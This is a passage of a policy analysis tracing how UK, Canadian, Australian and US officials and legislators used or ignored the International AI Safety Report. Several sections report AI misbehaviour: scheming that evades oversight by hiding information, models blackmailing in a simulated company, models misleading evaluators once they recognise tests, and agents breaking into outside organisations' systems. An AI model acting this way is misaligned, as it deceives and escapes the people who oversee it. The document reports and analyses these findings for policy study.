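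The Joint Committee on Human Rights continued its inquiry over the winter. *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025) records that it heard from Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School and Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville on 17 December. It questioned Narayan on 25 February 2026, noting at the start of the session that he had recently attended a conference in New Delhi. The second full edition of the Report had come out earlier that month, so the January 2025 text was no longer the latest summary of the science.

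### Ministers' answers without the Report

On 16 July 2025 an MP asked the technology secretary what he was doing to raise awareness of the potential risks of AI. Feryal Clark, then the minister responsible for AI, replied on 24 July without mentioning the Report, although the government had published its nearly 300 pages on that subject six months earlier. Her answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), begins "We are hugely optimistic" and lists the National Security Strategy, the Chronic Risk Analysis (a government assessment of long-term dangers) and the AI Security Institute.

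This absence is more significant than most because the question fell squarely within the Report's scope, the Report had already been published, and Clark named two other documents on the risks of AI. She said the Chronic Risk Analysis warned that AI might outpace safety measures, be misused, and disrupt society and the economy. The Report covers all of these risks at greater length. But the documents she chose were recent, both from June, and they stated the government's own position, which the Report expressly does not do. Clark also described the risks of advanced AI as "serious security risks", a narrower category than the Report's. An official drafting the reply may simply have chosen the newest government publications.

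Narayan gave similar answers in December. The House of Lords Library quotes a written answer of 17 December in which he said that loss of control "is taken seriously by many experts and warrants close attention". This agrees with the Report, but he could have based it on many other sources.

### The debate on AI safety

The debate of 10 December took place in Westminster Hall, a second chamber where MPs debate without voting. Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, opened it by defining AI safety as the possibility that AI systems "could directly harm or kill people". He listed autonomous weapons, cyberattacks, biological threats and systems that escape human control. All but the weapons are major topics of the Report. None of the speakers named the Report or either Key Update, the second of which had come out 15 days earlier. They included Onwurah, who spoke several times and had received her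 copy of the Report in January.

Mohamed quoted Bengio as saying that if people build AIs that are smarter than humans, not aligned with them and competing with them, "then we're basically cooked". Ben Lake, of the Welsh party Plaid Cymru, noted that Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton had called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at every mental task, until there is a broad scientific consensus that it can be developed safely. Both MPs were citing Bengio's personal views, which give a stronger warning than the Report and don't reflect its contributors' disagreement about loss of control.

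Mohamed thanked two members of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems, and encouraged all MPs to read its briefing. This may explain his choice of quotations. Most of the other speakers had three minutes each, which left little time to set out what experts disagree about.

The Report and its Updates would have strengthened some of the speeches and complicated others.

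| Subject | In the debate | In the Report or a Key Update |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Mohamed: job losses are "happening now" | Report: large-scale effects disputed; first Key Update: total employment and wages had hardly changed |
| Scams and fake content | Mohamed: AI-enabled scams rose by more than 450% in a year | Report: scams are well established, but there are no reliable statistics on how often fake content does harm |
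| Bias | Russell: AI pictures of female solicitors show them barely clothed | Report: biased output is well established |
| Company promises | Anneliese Dodds: doubts that companies are keeping to international agreements | Second Key Update: one study found that companies had kept voluntary commitments inconsistently |

Dodds, a Labour MP and former minister, asked for a bill with compulsory testing of frontier models before release and more openness from companies about safety. She told Narayan that she did "not completely agree" with the government's view that companies were honouring their agreements. The second Key Update contained recent evidence on this question from a source that the government had supported. Dodds had the most to gain from citing it, but she cited only her own parliamentary questions.

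The first Key Update would have corrected Mohamed's claim about jobs more directly than any other. He presented job losses as already under way, but the analysis he relied on was a forecast, which found up to 8 million British jobs "at risk" from automation.

Lake asked the government to use its "unique convening power" to bring the major AI countries together for another safety summit. He thought the summits since Bletchley, including the one in Paris, had put economic growth first. Ben Spencer, for the Conservatives, thought it naive to expect hostile states to observe international rules on AI. Narayan answered Lake by listing British work at the G7, the OECD and the UN, along with agreements with the United States, Germany and Japan. He said the UK was working with allies to "share scientific insights", but did not mention the Report, for which his own department's AI Security Institute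 was running the secretariat. This omission is harder to explain than Mohamed's, because the minister had been asked about international leadership on AI safety and the Report was a good example.

On legislation, Narayan said only that the government does not speculate about future bills. Liz Kendall, who had succeeded Kyle as technology secretary, had told Onwurah's committee on 3 December that she preferred to legislate on particular problems, and she did not commit to a single, comprehensive AI bill. The Report could support either approach, since it does not say whether a government should have one AI law or several.

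### The House of Lords Library briefing

The fullest use of the Report in either parliament came from staff who summarise evidence for members. The House of Lords Library prepared a briefing for a debate on 8 January 2026, in which Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative peer, was to ask how the government would keep advanced AI "safe and controllable". His question quoted the head of MI5, Sir Ken McCallum, who had warned on 16 October 2025 of autonomous AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control". McCallum spoke the day after the first Key Update came out, but the passage the Library quotes mentions only British bodies.

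Ten of the first eighteen notes in the briefing cite the Report, all for pages 100 to 108, where the experts discuss loss of control. The Library's explanation of how it could happen follows those pages closely:

- *Passive loss of control* means that people stop exercising proper oversight. AI decisions may become too opaque, complex or fast to check, people may trust automated decisions too much, or competition may push organisations to automate more than they can supervise.
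- *Active loss of control* means that AI systems undermine human control. Someone might design a system to do this, or it might result from "misalignment", in which a system behaves in ways that conflict with what people intend or value.

Library staff then described how misalignment might lead to scheming, in which a system pursues its goals by evading oversight, for example by hiding information. They supplemented the Report with newer research, such as a study in which AI models with harmless business goals resorted to blackmail in a simulated company.

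The briefing keeps the uncertainty that the New York sponsors removed. It says that the likelihood of loss of control is unclear, and that experts disagree about "when, if ever" active loss of control will become a significant risk. It also quotes the Report's remark that some systems had begun to show "rudimentary versions" of the abilities needed to undermine oversight. It makes one clear but minor mistake about the Report itself, saying that the 30 countries at the Bletchley summit had commissioned it, while Kyle's letter gives that role to the UK.

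For policy options the Library had to look elsewhere. It summarised proposals from four organisations:

- The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, wanted compulsory testing before release and powers for regulators to intervene.
- ControlAI, a campaign group with the support of more than 100 parliamentarians, wanted a ban on superintelligence.
- RAND, which the government had commissioned to study emergencies involving loss of control, recommended a shared definition of such incidents, plans for containing them, and possibly compulsory reporting.
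- The Centre for AI Safety, an American non-profit, proposed that countries agree on ways to shut down systems that escape control, and that cloud companies be liable for such systems running on their hardware.

This division of labour fits the Report's purpose quite well. A peer could learn from the Report what the danger was and how sure the experts were, then compare different groups' proposals for dealing with it. The Library left out the Report's account of safeguards and their weaknesses, which would have helped readers judge whether the four sets of proposals were likely to work.

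Any peer who repeated the briefing's distinction between passive and active loss of control would have been citing the Report indirectly. Fairfax was less cautious than the Library. He opened the debate by calling the advent of superintelligence "the most pressing issue facing humanity" (Hansard, 2026). The Library had described superintelligence as hypothetical and noted a debate about whether it could threaten human existence.

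The briefing is also the only one of these British documents that cites a Key Update. It says that, according to experts, AI systems are "currently not capable of undermining human control", and a note to this statement cites page 103 of the Report and page 20 of the first Key Update. Library staff consulted one of their sources on 22 December 2025, so they finished the briefing in late December or early January. By then the Report's evidence was a year old and could not support the word "currently" on its own. The Key Update showed that the finding still held in October.

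Library staff therefore used the Update to confirm the January text rather than correct it. They used the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published on 18 December, for signs of change. It found that some of the capabilities a model would need to evade control were improving. Staff also dated the Update 5 October, but the correct date is 15 October (PR Newswire, *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, 2025).

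### Canada's ethics committee

Canada has close ties to the Report, since Bengio works in Montreal and his institute, Mila, helped to run the project. In autumn 2025 the House of Commons committee on access to information, privacy and ethics began studying the challenges of AI and how to regulate it, as Luc Thériault of the Bloc Québécois had proposed. The House of Commons of Canada's *Evidence* (2025) for 26 November, the day after the second Key Update, shows how the committee heard about the science.

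Malo Bourgon, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, told the committee that the race to superintelligence would by default end in loss of control and probably in human extinction. To show that others shared his concern, he cited Bengio and Hinton. Both had signed a one-sentence statement in 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He did not mention the Report in his opening statement. Thériault said the same warning had struck him, but attributed it to the "Statement on Superintelligence", a more recent call for a ban, which Lake cited at Westminster two weeks later.

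Both statements are short enough for a committee to absorb in a minute, and their signatories agree with every word. The Report would have taken far longer to explain and would not have supported Bourgon's confidence about the outcome, but members would have learned from it how many serious experts did not share that confidence.

The other witness that day, the lawyer Antoine Guilmain, argued almost the opposite. He told members that newer, faster and heavier laws are not necessarily better, and that "slow and steady often proves the wiser approach". He pointed to the EU, which had just proposed to delay and simplify parts of its AI Act, and to Canada's own abandoned AI bill, which he thought had demanded more assessments than companies could carry out. Five days later, Connor Leahy, the head of the AI safety company Conjecture, warned that once AI systems are good enough to build better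 ones, "it might already be too late", according to the House of Commons of Canada's *Evidence* (2025) for 1 December.

Between them, Guilmain and Leahy set out both halves of the evidence dilemma. Neither mentioned the Report in his opening statement, and there is no sign that either took the argument from it. Lawyers and AI safety campaigners had been making these arguments for years, so a speaker who describes the dilemma has not necessarily borrowed its structure from the Report.

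Members could have used a neutral account of the science. Gabriel Hardy, a Conservative, remarked that the witnesses so far seemed to have "very wide-ranging opinions", some stressing the dangers and others the benefits. On 26 November his colleague Michael Barrett asked Bourgon whether voluntary codes were enough to prevent the worst outcomes, or whether Canada needed a moratorium on development until there were robust rules. Bourgon replied that one country's restraint would not stop others, so the best chance lay in an international agreement. The second Key Update dealt at length with companies' voluntary commitments and how well they had kept them, but it had been published only the day before, so the committee could not reasonably have been expected to have read it.

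Leahy also told members that there were "no legally binding AI safety regulations" to protect consumers and humanity. If he meant worldwide, he was wrong, because the EU's duties for the most capable models already applied, though they were not yet enforceable.

Linda Lapointe, a Liberal, asked how important it was for countries to have public testing bodies such as the Canadian AI Safety Institute. Gabriel Alfour, Conjecture's technology chief, answered that knowing the state of the art was important, but that there were already enough worrying results and governments should now "actually act". His answer rejects the main idea behind California's law, that a government should first gather better evidence. In support, he said that some AI systems could already manipulate people and had sometimes broken containment. The Report had been more cautious about manipulation and loss of control.

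### Testimony by Bengio

Bengio had not yet appeared before the ethics committee when it heard Bourgon. At that meeting, Thériault referred to Bengio as someone "whom we will have before the committee", according to openparliament.ca, which republishes Canadian parliamentary records. Thériault had read Bengio's views on loss of control in the Montreal newspaper *La Presse*.

In 2026 Bengio gave evidence to committees of both houses of the Canadian Parliament. He appeared by video before the House of Commons committee, alongside the privacy scholar Colin Bennett and the law professor Michael Geist. The Senate committee was studying the effects of AI on Canada, including its risks and social impact.

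An author's testimony and an MP's citation are different kinds of evidence that a legislature used the Report. If Bengio presents the Report's findings to a committee, legislators wanted to hear from him, but he made the choice to use the Report. If members then repeated the findings in their own recommendations, that would count as use by the legislature. Committees may also invite him as a pioneer of the field or a prominent campaigner, and in that role he is free to make claims that the Report's other contributors would not accept.

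### Official circulation in Australia

Australia's industry department went further than Kyle had in distributing the Report, republishing it and both Key Updates on its own website. Its copy of the International AI Safety Report's *Second key update* (2025) has the same date as the original, 25 November.

The department also named Liming Zhu, a research director at the national science agency CSIRO, as Australia's representative on the Report's advisory panel. It listed four Australian contributors from industry and civil society: the Gradient Institute, Old Ways New, Harmony Intelligence and Good Ancestors Policy.

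Republishing all three documents made them easier to find and associated the department with the project. The page on the second Key Update was last updated in June 2026, after the next full edition had come out. But this does not show that Australian officials drew on the science when they wrote the National AI Plan or designed the AI Safety Institute that the government announced in late 2025. The department could have hosted the documents as a courtesy to a project it helped to staff, without its ministers reading them.

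## The UK AI Opportunities Action Plan and later government policy

The British government commissioned the Report, housed its secretariat and published it before Australia's government did. Britain's best-known AI policy document, the AI Opportunities Action Plan, came out on 13 January 2025, sixteen days before the Report, so it could have cited only the interim edition of May 2024. Neither the plan nor the government's response to it cites that edition, and the first official progress report on the plan, a year later, does not cite the January edition either. The main British policy statements to cite the Report date from February 2025, when Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, used it to explain why he was renaming the AI Safety Institute.

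### The Action Plan and the interim edition

In his statement in UK Parliament's *Publication of the AI Opportunities Action Plan and the Government Response* (2025), Kyle said he had commissioned the plan in July 2024 from Matt Clifford, a technology entrepreneur and chair of a public research agency. The UK Government had published the interim edition of the International AI Safety Report two months earlier. Clifford almost certainly knew of it, because he had helped to prepare the Bletchley summit, which led to the report.

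The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) contains 50 recommendations and 19 footnotes, none of which refers to the interim edition. Clifford cited the Stanford AI Index for the number of AI graduates, and a study of Google's impact in the UK for the claim that AI could add £400 billion to the economy by 2030. Two footnotes refer only to interviews with business leaders. Some give the date he consulted a source, and the latest is 3 December 2024, more than six months after the interim edition came out.

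Clifford cited almost no sources for his forecasts about the technology itself. He wrote that developers trained the frontier models of 2024 with 10,000 times as much computing power as those of 2019, and that similar growth was likely by 2029. In a footnote elsewhere, he assumed that computing needs would grow fourfold a year, which comes to only about 1,000 times over five years. The January Report gives the same fourfold rate for training computation, but researchers were already using that figure widely, so the match does not show that Clifford took it from the interim edition.

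Clifford also judged that experts, on balance, expected rapid progress to continue, whereas the January Report said that anything from slow to extremely rapid progress was possible. From that judgement he argued that the risks of investing too little "seem much greater than the risks from the opposite", and he called the plan an "asymmetric bet". His argument has the same form as the evidence dilemma, but he applied it to data centres and start-ups instead of safeguards, and he said which error was worse.

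On safety, he advised the government to "continue to support and grow the AI Safety Institute" and to expand its research on model testing, the foundations of safety and society's resilience. He valued the Institute partly for the international influence it gave Britain. He also wanted ministers to clarify quickly how they would regulate frontier models, without damaging the trust the Institute had built up. But he wrote very little about the dangers themselves, a subject on which the interim edition would have been useful to him.

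The official response, also titled *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), accepted this recommendation. The government also promised to consult on a law to protect the public from "critical risks associated with the next generation of the most powerful AI models", and said it intended to make the Institute a statutory body. It gave spring 2025 as the date. The response cites no research on those critical risks.

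### The renaming of the AI Safety Institute

On 14 February 2025, Kyle announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute (*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*). Its scientists would study chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and the ways AI might undermine human control. He said they were "not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination".

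Towards the end of the speech, Kyle discussed AI agents that act on their own. He said the Report, "led by Yoshua Bengio", warned that risks could come from the models themselves as well as from malicious users. Ten days later he repeated the passage almost word for word in a written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025). He used it again the same day in a letter to Chi Onwurah, the chair of the Commons science committee (Kyle, 2025).

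The passage fairly but very briefly summarises the difference between two of the Report's categories, malicious use and malfunctions. Kyle referred to a "possibility" and added that nobody yet knew the full extent of these risks, so he kept some of the uncertainty that the sponsors of New York's RAISE Act had removed. In Munich he went further in his own name, saying that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic and "must be avoided at all costs", but he left that sentence out of both the statement and the letter.

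Kyle's choice of risk is more questionable. In the same speech, he cited the Report on loss of control, a risk its experts disagreed about, and ruled out work on bias, which the Report describes as well established. He told Onwurah that other parts of his department were dealing with bias through a programme called the Fairness Innovation Challenge and through work on AI assurance, which checks whether systems perform as claimed. That is a reasonable answer, because the Report does not specify which public body should study which risk.

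Kyle used the Report only for future risks and relied on other evidence for present dangers. The Institute had found in its own tests that models could answer chemistry and biology questions at PhD level, and that people could get round the safeguards of every model it had examined. Kyle also described a theft of $25 million by criminals who used live deepfakes on a video call, and said that reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse material to the Internet Watch Foundation had quadrupled in a year.

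The UK government's press release of the same day, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, does not mention the Report. In it, Kyle insisted that the work of the Institute "won't change". If he was right, the Report cannot have altered the Institute's research programme, and his citations of it were symbolic. They helped him present the new name as a response to science as well as to a change in political mood. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, objected in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* that a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory pointed towards the security services using frontier AI, even though these systems had serious cyber vulnerabilities.

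### Later plans and progress reports

In June 2025 the UK government published its *Digital and Technologies Sector Plan*, the part of its Industrial Strategy that covers AI and five other technologies. Kyle's foreword and the executive summary do not mention the Report. The summary's seven endnotes cite market data, pages about Nobel prizes and government documents, and its paragraph on AI is about carrying out the Action Plan. Kyle wrote in the foreword that "now is no time for caution", four months after warning in Munich against ignoring the risks from AI models. The two remarks are compatible, since the foreword is about investing in uncertain technologies, including quantum scanners and engineered biology, but they show how differently he wrote for investors and for a security conference.

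The compute roadmap, a plan for the country's supercomputers and data centres, overlaps with the Report mainly on AI's environmental harm, which the Report lists as a systemic risk. Given that subject, the lack of a citation to the Report would be little evidence of what ministers think of AI safety research.

The first progress report on the Action Plan, the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), is a much better test because it came out in January 2026, a year after the Report and two months after the second Key Update, and has a section on safety. Officials listed £240 million in funding for the Institute, more than 100 researchers, tests of 30 frontier models, ten conference papers and a study of AI persuasion in *Science*. They also cited the Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published the month before, and described the Institute as "a global reference point for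 AI safety". They did not list the Report, although it would have fitted very well.

The AI Security Institute's director also left the International AI Safety Report out of *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025). He chose ten achievements, including international collaboration, for which he cited a network of government testing bodies. But the Institute's *Fourth progress report*, from May 2024, had listed the publication of the interim edition among the Institute's recent work.

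The Institute's staff were still working on the project. The second Key Update lists eight people from the Institute and five from Mila as the secretariat, and the Crown still owns the document. But the project had acquired a more separate identity. The government has withdrawn its web page for the January edition by Bengio and colleagues, and directs readers to the Report's website for updates and future editions. If the Institute wants the Report to look independent, it has a good reason not to claim it as an achievement.

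### Explanations for the missing citations

The Action Plan does not cite the January Report because the plan was published first. Timing does not explain why Clifford did not cite the interim edition, or why the 2026 progress report does not cite the January Report.

The style of strategy documents better explains why the Action Plan does not cite the Report. Most of Clifford's footnotes are about skills, procurement and the savings from AI in offices, and he gave no reference even for his most important forecasts. The government's response has no footnotes. Because both documents cite so little, the missing citation does not show that their writers singled out the Report for omission. The progress report contains many links, but most lead to official announcements and programmes.

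A division of labour between growth and security teams probably partly explains the Report's omission. Kyle set up an AI Opportunities Unit in his department to follow the Action Plan, while the Report's secretariat sat in the Institute, so different officials may have drafted the documents without consulting each other. The February statements fit this explanation because they mention the Report when discussing security. But Kyle wrote the forewords to both the Action Plan and the digital plan, and knew the Report well enough to cite it in between. Separate teams also cannot explain why Beaumont, whose own staff ran the secretariat, omitted the Report.

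There is also good evidence that the government changed its priorities deliberately. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *Unpacking the UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan*, described a shift from "safety and risk" to "opportunity and growth". According to Taylor Wessing's *UK government's AI SWOT analysis is heavily in favour of AI opportunities* (2025), the government acknowledged that the plan focused less on safety than on productivity and public services. But ministers accepted the advice to expand the Institute and then funded it. They put growth first without rejecting research on the dangers, and they did not dispute the Report's findings in these documents.

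The most convincing explanation for the documents of late 2025 and 2026 is that the government now had its own evidence. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes the Institute's findings as a "shared evidence base" that officials would use to inform policy decisions. Governments had wanted the International AI Safety Report for much the same purpose. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* had the advantage of drawing on two years of the Institute's own tests, and ministers could present it as a British success. Ministers took a similar approach to jobs, which the International AI Safety Report also covers. The progress report announced a Future of Work Unit to provide "authoritative evidence" on AI and the labour market.

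None of this rules out conceptual use. Officials who helped run the Report's secretariat worked alongside the people who tested models and briefed ministers. What they learned could have reached policy without any citation, but the published documents cannot show whether it did.

### The promised bill on frontier AI

A bill would have been the natural place for instrumental use of the report, because its drafters would have had to choose which models and risks to cover and what companies must do before release. A consultation would also have produced drafts and responses that researchers could check for changes.

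No bill appeared in spring 2025, and at the end of the year a parliamentary witness was still waiting for the consultation. By then Liz Kendall had replaced Kyle, and she preferred laws on particular problems. The January 2026 progress report does not mention the bill, although the government had promised to consult on it in response to one of the recommendations the report tracks.

Keir Starmer announced his resignation as prime minister in June 2026, and Andy Burnham took office in July. In September, Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* found no progress on the bill under the new government. Parliament's human rights committee called for a bill that month. Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a private member's bill to ban artificial superintelligence, with a second reading due on 13 November. Such bills rarely become law without government support.

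The campaign group ControlAI drafted Sobel's bill. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes the bill's definition of superintelligence, which covers a system that can seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities. This resembles the Report's account of loss of control, but ControlAI had been campaigning on the subject for years and did not need the Report for the idea. The Report also does not support a ban as such.

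The government began to act in October, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into outside organisations' systems. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that ministers were struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should address. Four days later, Narayan (2026) promised in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* to "legislate wherever necessary". The plans included possible changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before the House of Lords, and a way to report serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that there was "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

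Her first point soon needed revising. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reported on 24 October that the government had proposed a new clause for the cyber bill that would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. The clause is the closest the government has come to the law it promised in January 2025, but it would be added to a bill on another subject.

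Burnham's warnings went further than his plans for legislation. On 30 November 2026 he told a committee of MPs that AI was approaching a tipping point at which it could improve itself without human direction. As evidence he cited a letter from the AI Security Institute, now part of the Cabinet Office. According to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), the Institute believed, but was not certain, that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to control them. Kyle had cited the Report for a similar warning in February 2025, but Burnham could cite his own officials.

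In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Burnham proposed international guardrails under which developers would report risks and incidents and independent experts would check their work. He wants the G20 to agree on the guardrails at a summit in Manchester in November 2027. The proposal's resemblance to the Report is not evidence that he used it, because California's working group had recommended similar measures in 2025 and the idea predates that recommendation.

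Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported on 2 December that the government would seek international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law. If the bill has to wait for the summit, its drafters will probably consult a later edition of the Report, because the January 2025 text will be almost three years old by then.

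## The US AI Action Plan and federal policy

America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, never mentions the Report. The British government's AI Opportunities Action Plan predates the Report, but the American plan came out six months after it, so timing cannot explain the omission. None of the other main federal texts on AI from that year mentions the Report either. But the US Department of Commerce had a seat on the Report's advisory panel under both Joe Biden and Donald Trump, and the plan promises research on several problems that the Report describes. By February 2026 the United States was the only one of the original 30 countries not to back the new edition.

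### The January order and the Paris speech

On 23 January 2025, six days before the Report appeared, Trump signed the order that led to the plan, the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025). It calls for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The Benton Institute's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* quotes the order's central aim to "sustain and enhance America's global artificial intelligence (AI) dominance" and its 180-day deadline for an action plan. The order also required officials to review policies that stemmed from Biden's October 2023 AI order, which Trump had revoked on his first day in office.

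The order cites no research, and only the interim edition of the Report was available when it was issued. An entry in a policy database of the OECD (2026), one of the bodies that nominated a member of the Report's panel, describes the order as a "fundamental reorientation" away from managing risks. A national contact point submitted the entry and an OECD analyst revised it, so the description may partly come from the US government.

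Vice President JD Vance spoke at the Paris summit on 11 February, almost two weeks after the Report was published. He said that his subject was AI opportunity and that safety had been the theme of an earlier summit (GZERO Media, *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*, 2025). He said nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety" and that the winners would be those who built power plants and chip factories (The Washington Times, 2025). He warned that "excessive regulation" could cripple the industry (Los Angeles Times, *JD Vance rails against 'excessive' AI regulation in rebuke to Europe*, 2025).

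In the widely reported passages of the speech, Vance neither named the Report nor disputed anything in it. He criticized the agenda of the Bletchley summit, which had also produced the Report. He presented safety and opportunity as competing goals, whereas the French and British ministers had written in their foreword to the Report that there would be "no adoption of this technology without safety".

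The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* welcomed the speech as a "full-throated rejection" of precautionary regulation. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity", according to Tech.co's *US and UK Fail To Sign AI Safety Declaration*. Unlike Amodei, Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, relied on the Report in his criticism. He said the summit should at least have addressed the security concerns raised in the Report, according to the Taipei Times (2025). The newspaper described the Report as "signed by more than 150 experts", which overstates their number and makes a scientific review sound like a joint appeal.

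### The sources cited in the Action Plan

All 30 footnotes in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) cite American federal sources. Fourteen cite statutes and ten cite presidential orders or memoranda. The other six cite Vance's speech in Paris, two memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget, a Department of Energy page and two publications of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

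Only one of these sources, a NIST study of how well software detects deepfakes, is scientific research. The plan cites the other NIST publication, a framework for managing AI risks, in order to call for officials to remove its references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

The plan gives no source for its scientific claims, such as the statement that the inner workings of frontier systems are "poorly understood". It cites no university, company, think tank or foreign government. The lack of a citation to the Report is therefore poor evidence of what officials thought of it. Britain's 2026 progress report does not mention the Report either, and that omission is stronger evidence because the document listed comparable work.

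In its section on international bodies, the AI Action Plan criticises too many of them for promoting "burdensome regulations" or vague codes of conduct, or for coming under the influence of Chinese companies. It names the United Nations and the OECD, both of which had nominated members of the Report's panel, but not the Report itself, although this was an obvious place to criticise it. The complaint would not have fitted the Report well, because the Report recommends no regulation.

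### Interpretability, testing and biosecurity

The closest match in wording concerns interpretability, the study of how models work internally. The White House wrote that technologists "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output". The International AI Safety Report had said in its key findings that techniques for explaining "why a general-purpose AI model produced any given output" were severely limited.

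The similarity does not show that the federal plan borrowed from the Report, because the observation was commonplace. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, illustrated the same point in its *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) with a blog post in which Anthropic called models a "black box". Federal officials also had a different reason for addressing the problem. They wanted AI they could trust in defence and intelligence work, and the federal plan proposed a research programme under the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency on interpretability, control and resistance to hostile inputs. But the programme could also serve the Report's purposes, because the Report had listed the internal workings of models among the questions where researchers broadly agreed that progress would help.

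The AI Action Plan says in its discussion of testing that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future" through cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. The Report also covers hacking and biological and chemical attacks, but its experts disagreed about the timing. The White House presented the forecast as its own, while the sponsors of New York's RAISE Act had attributed a similar one to the Report.

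The plan's list of dangers has a domestic precedent. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported in November 2024 that the federal AI Safety Institute had formed a taskforce to test models for national security risks. The taskforce's remit included nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. Officials could therefore have drawn up the plan's list without the International AI Safety Report, which was published two months later.

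The government was to run these tests "in partnership with frontier AI developers". The plan does not require companies to submit their models or to show that a model is safe before release, a requirement the Report had described as one way to ease the evidence dilemma. The plan therefore relies heavily on voluntary tests to reveal dangers. The first Key Update, published three months after the plan, described a few laboratory studies in which models recognised that they were being evaluated and misled the evaluators. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. The plan predates both publications, but it does include a promise to develop the science of evaluation.

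The biosecurity section contains one of the plan's few binding measures. Institutions that receive federal research money would have to buy synthetic DNA and similar material from suppliers that screen the sequences and verify their customers. Officials wanted enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". The measure acts early on a danger for which the Report found the evidence disputed. It also targets the physical work, which the Report said would still require resources and expertise from an attacker. The measure again has an older source, Biden's revoked order, which called for screening synthetic DNA.

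### Loss of control and lost jobs

The plan does not use the phrase "loss of control" or describe any scenario in which AI systems escape human control. The research on "AI control systems" could well help prevent such a scenario, and officials promised to monitor "emerging and unforeseen risks". But the danger they described was unpredictable behaviour in a sensitive application, such as a weapon. By contrast, California's SB 53, the EU Code and Peter Kyle's speech in Munich all explicitly addressed loss of control.

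By contrast, labour market harm gets more attention in the Action Plan than in the Californian and European texts. In their introduction, Trump's advisers Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio promised that AI would complement Americans' work rather than replace it. Later sections nevertheless propose money to retrain people who lose their jobs to AI, and a research hub in the Department of Labor to study AI's effects on the labour market and plan for several scenarios. The Report found that the scale of job losses is disputed, so collecting this evidence makes sense, but the advisers made their promise without it.

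On several other subjects, officials addressed an issue that the Report covers but mentioned only one side of it, or wanted something quite different.

| Subject | The Report | The Action Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Openly downloadable models | They help research and transparency, but nobody can recall all copies of a dangerous one | Promotes them for start-ups, government and research; does not discuss misuse |
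| Cyberattacks | Unclear whether AI will favour attackers or defenders | Defenders who adopt AI can "stay ahead of emerging threats" |
| Bias | Includes bias by race, gender, disability and political opinion | Concerned with "ideological bias"; government should buy only from developers of "objective" models |
| Environment | Fast-growing use of energy, water and raw materials | Faster permits and more power stations; rejects "radical climate dogma" |
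| Sexual deepfakes | A well-established harm | Cites a new law against them and proposes further measures on fake evidence in court |

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, the federal law on deepfakes, makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?*, it also requires websites to remove such images within 48 hours of a request. There is strong evidence of this harm, but SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes it. Nothing suggests that the Report prompted the law, which had support from both parties and the First Lady.

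The plan covers several of the same topics as the Report but doesn't use its distinctive wording or its three risk categories. Domestic policy and common knowledge among AI researchers are enough to explain the overlap.

### The administration's reasons and the critics' reply

When the plan came out, Rubio, the secretary of state, said in a White House statement (2025) that winning the AI race was "non-negotiable" because dominance in AI would promote prosperity and protect economic and national security. Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, added that the government had to put American workers at the centre and "avoid Orwellian uses of AI". The AI Action Plan argued that AI was "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage".

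That last argument is about one side of the evidence dilemma, the danger of acting too soon. Officials also took account of the danger of waiting too long, since they wanted tests, research and plans for responding to AI incidents. But they were much more specific about the drawbacks of rules than about the drawbacks of waiting. They also considered that a rival country might gain from American restraint, which the Report does not try to weigh.

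AEI's critique argues that the plan "overlooks several high-stakes gaps" where the federal government may need to do more, beginning with interpretability and the behaviour of models. "Overlooks" is too strong for interpretability, which has its own section in the plan, although officials set no budget or deadline for the research. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, praised that section and treated it as central to the plan. It objected to other provisions, including the threat to withhold money from states with "onerous" AI rules, which it thought might alienate Republicans who value states' autonomy.

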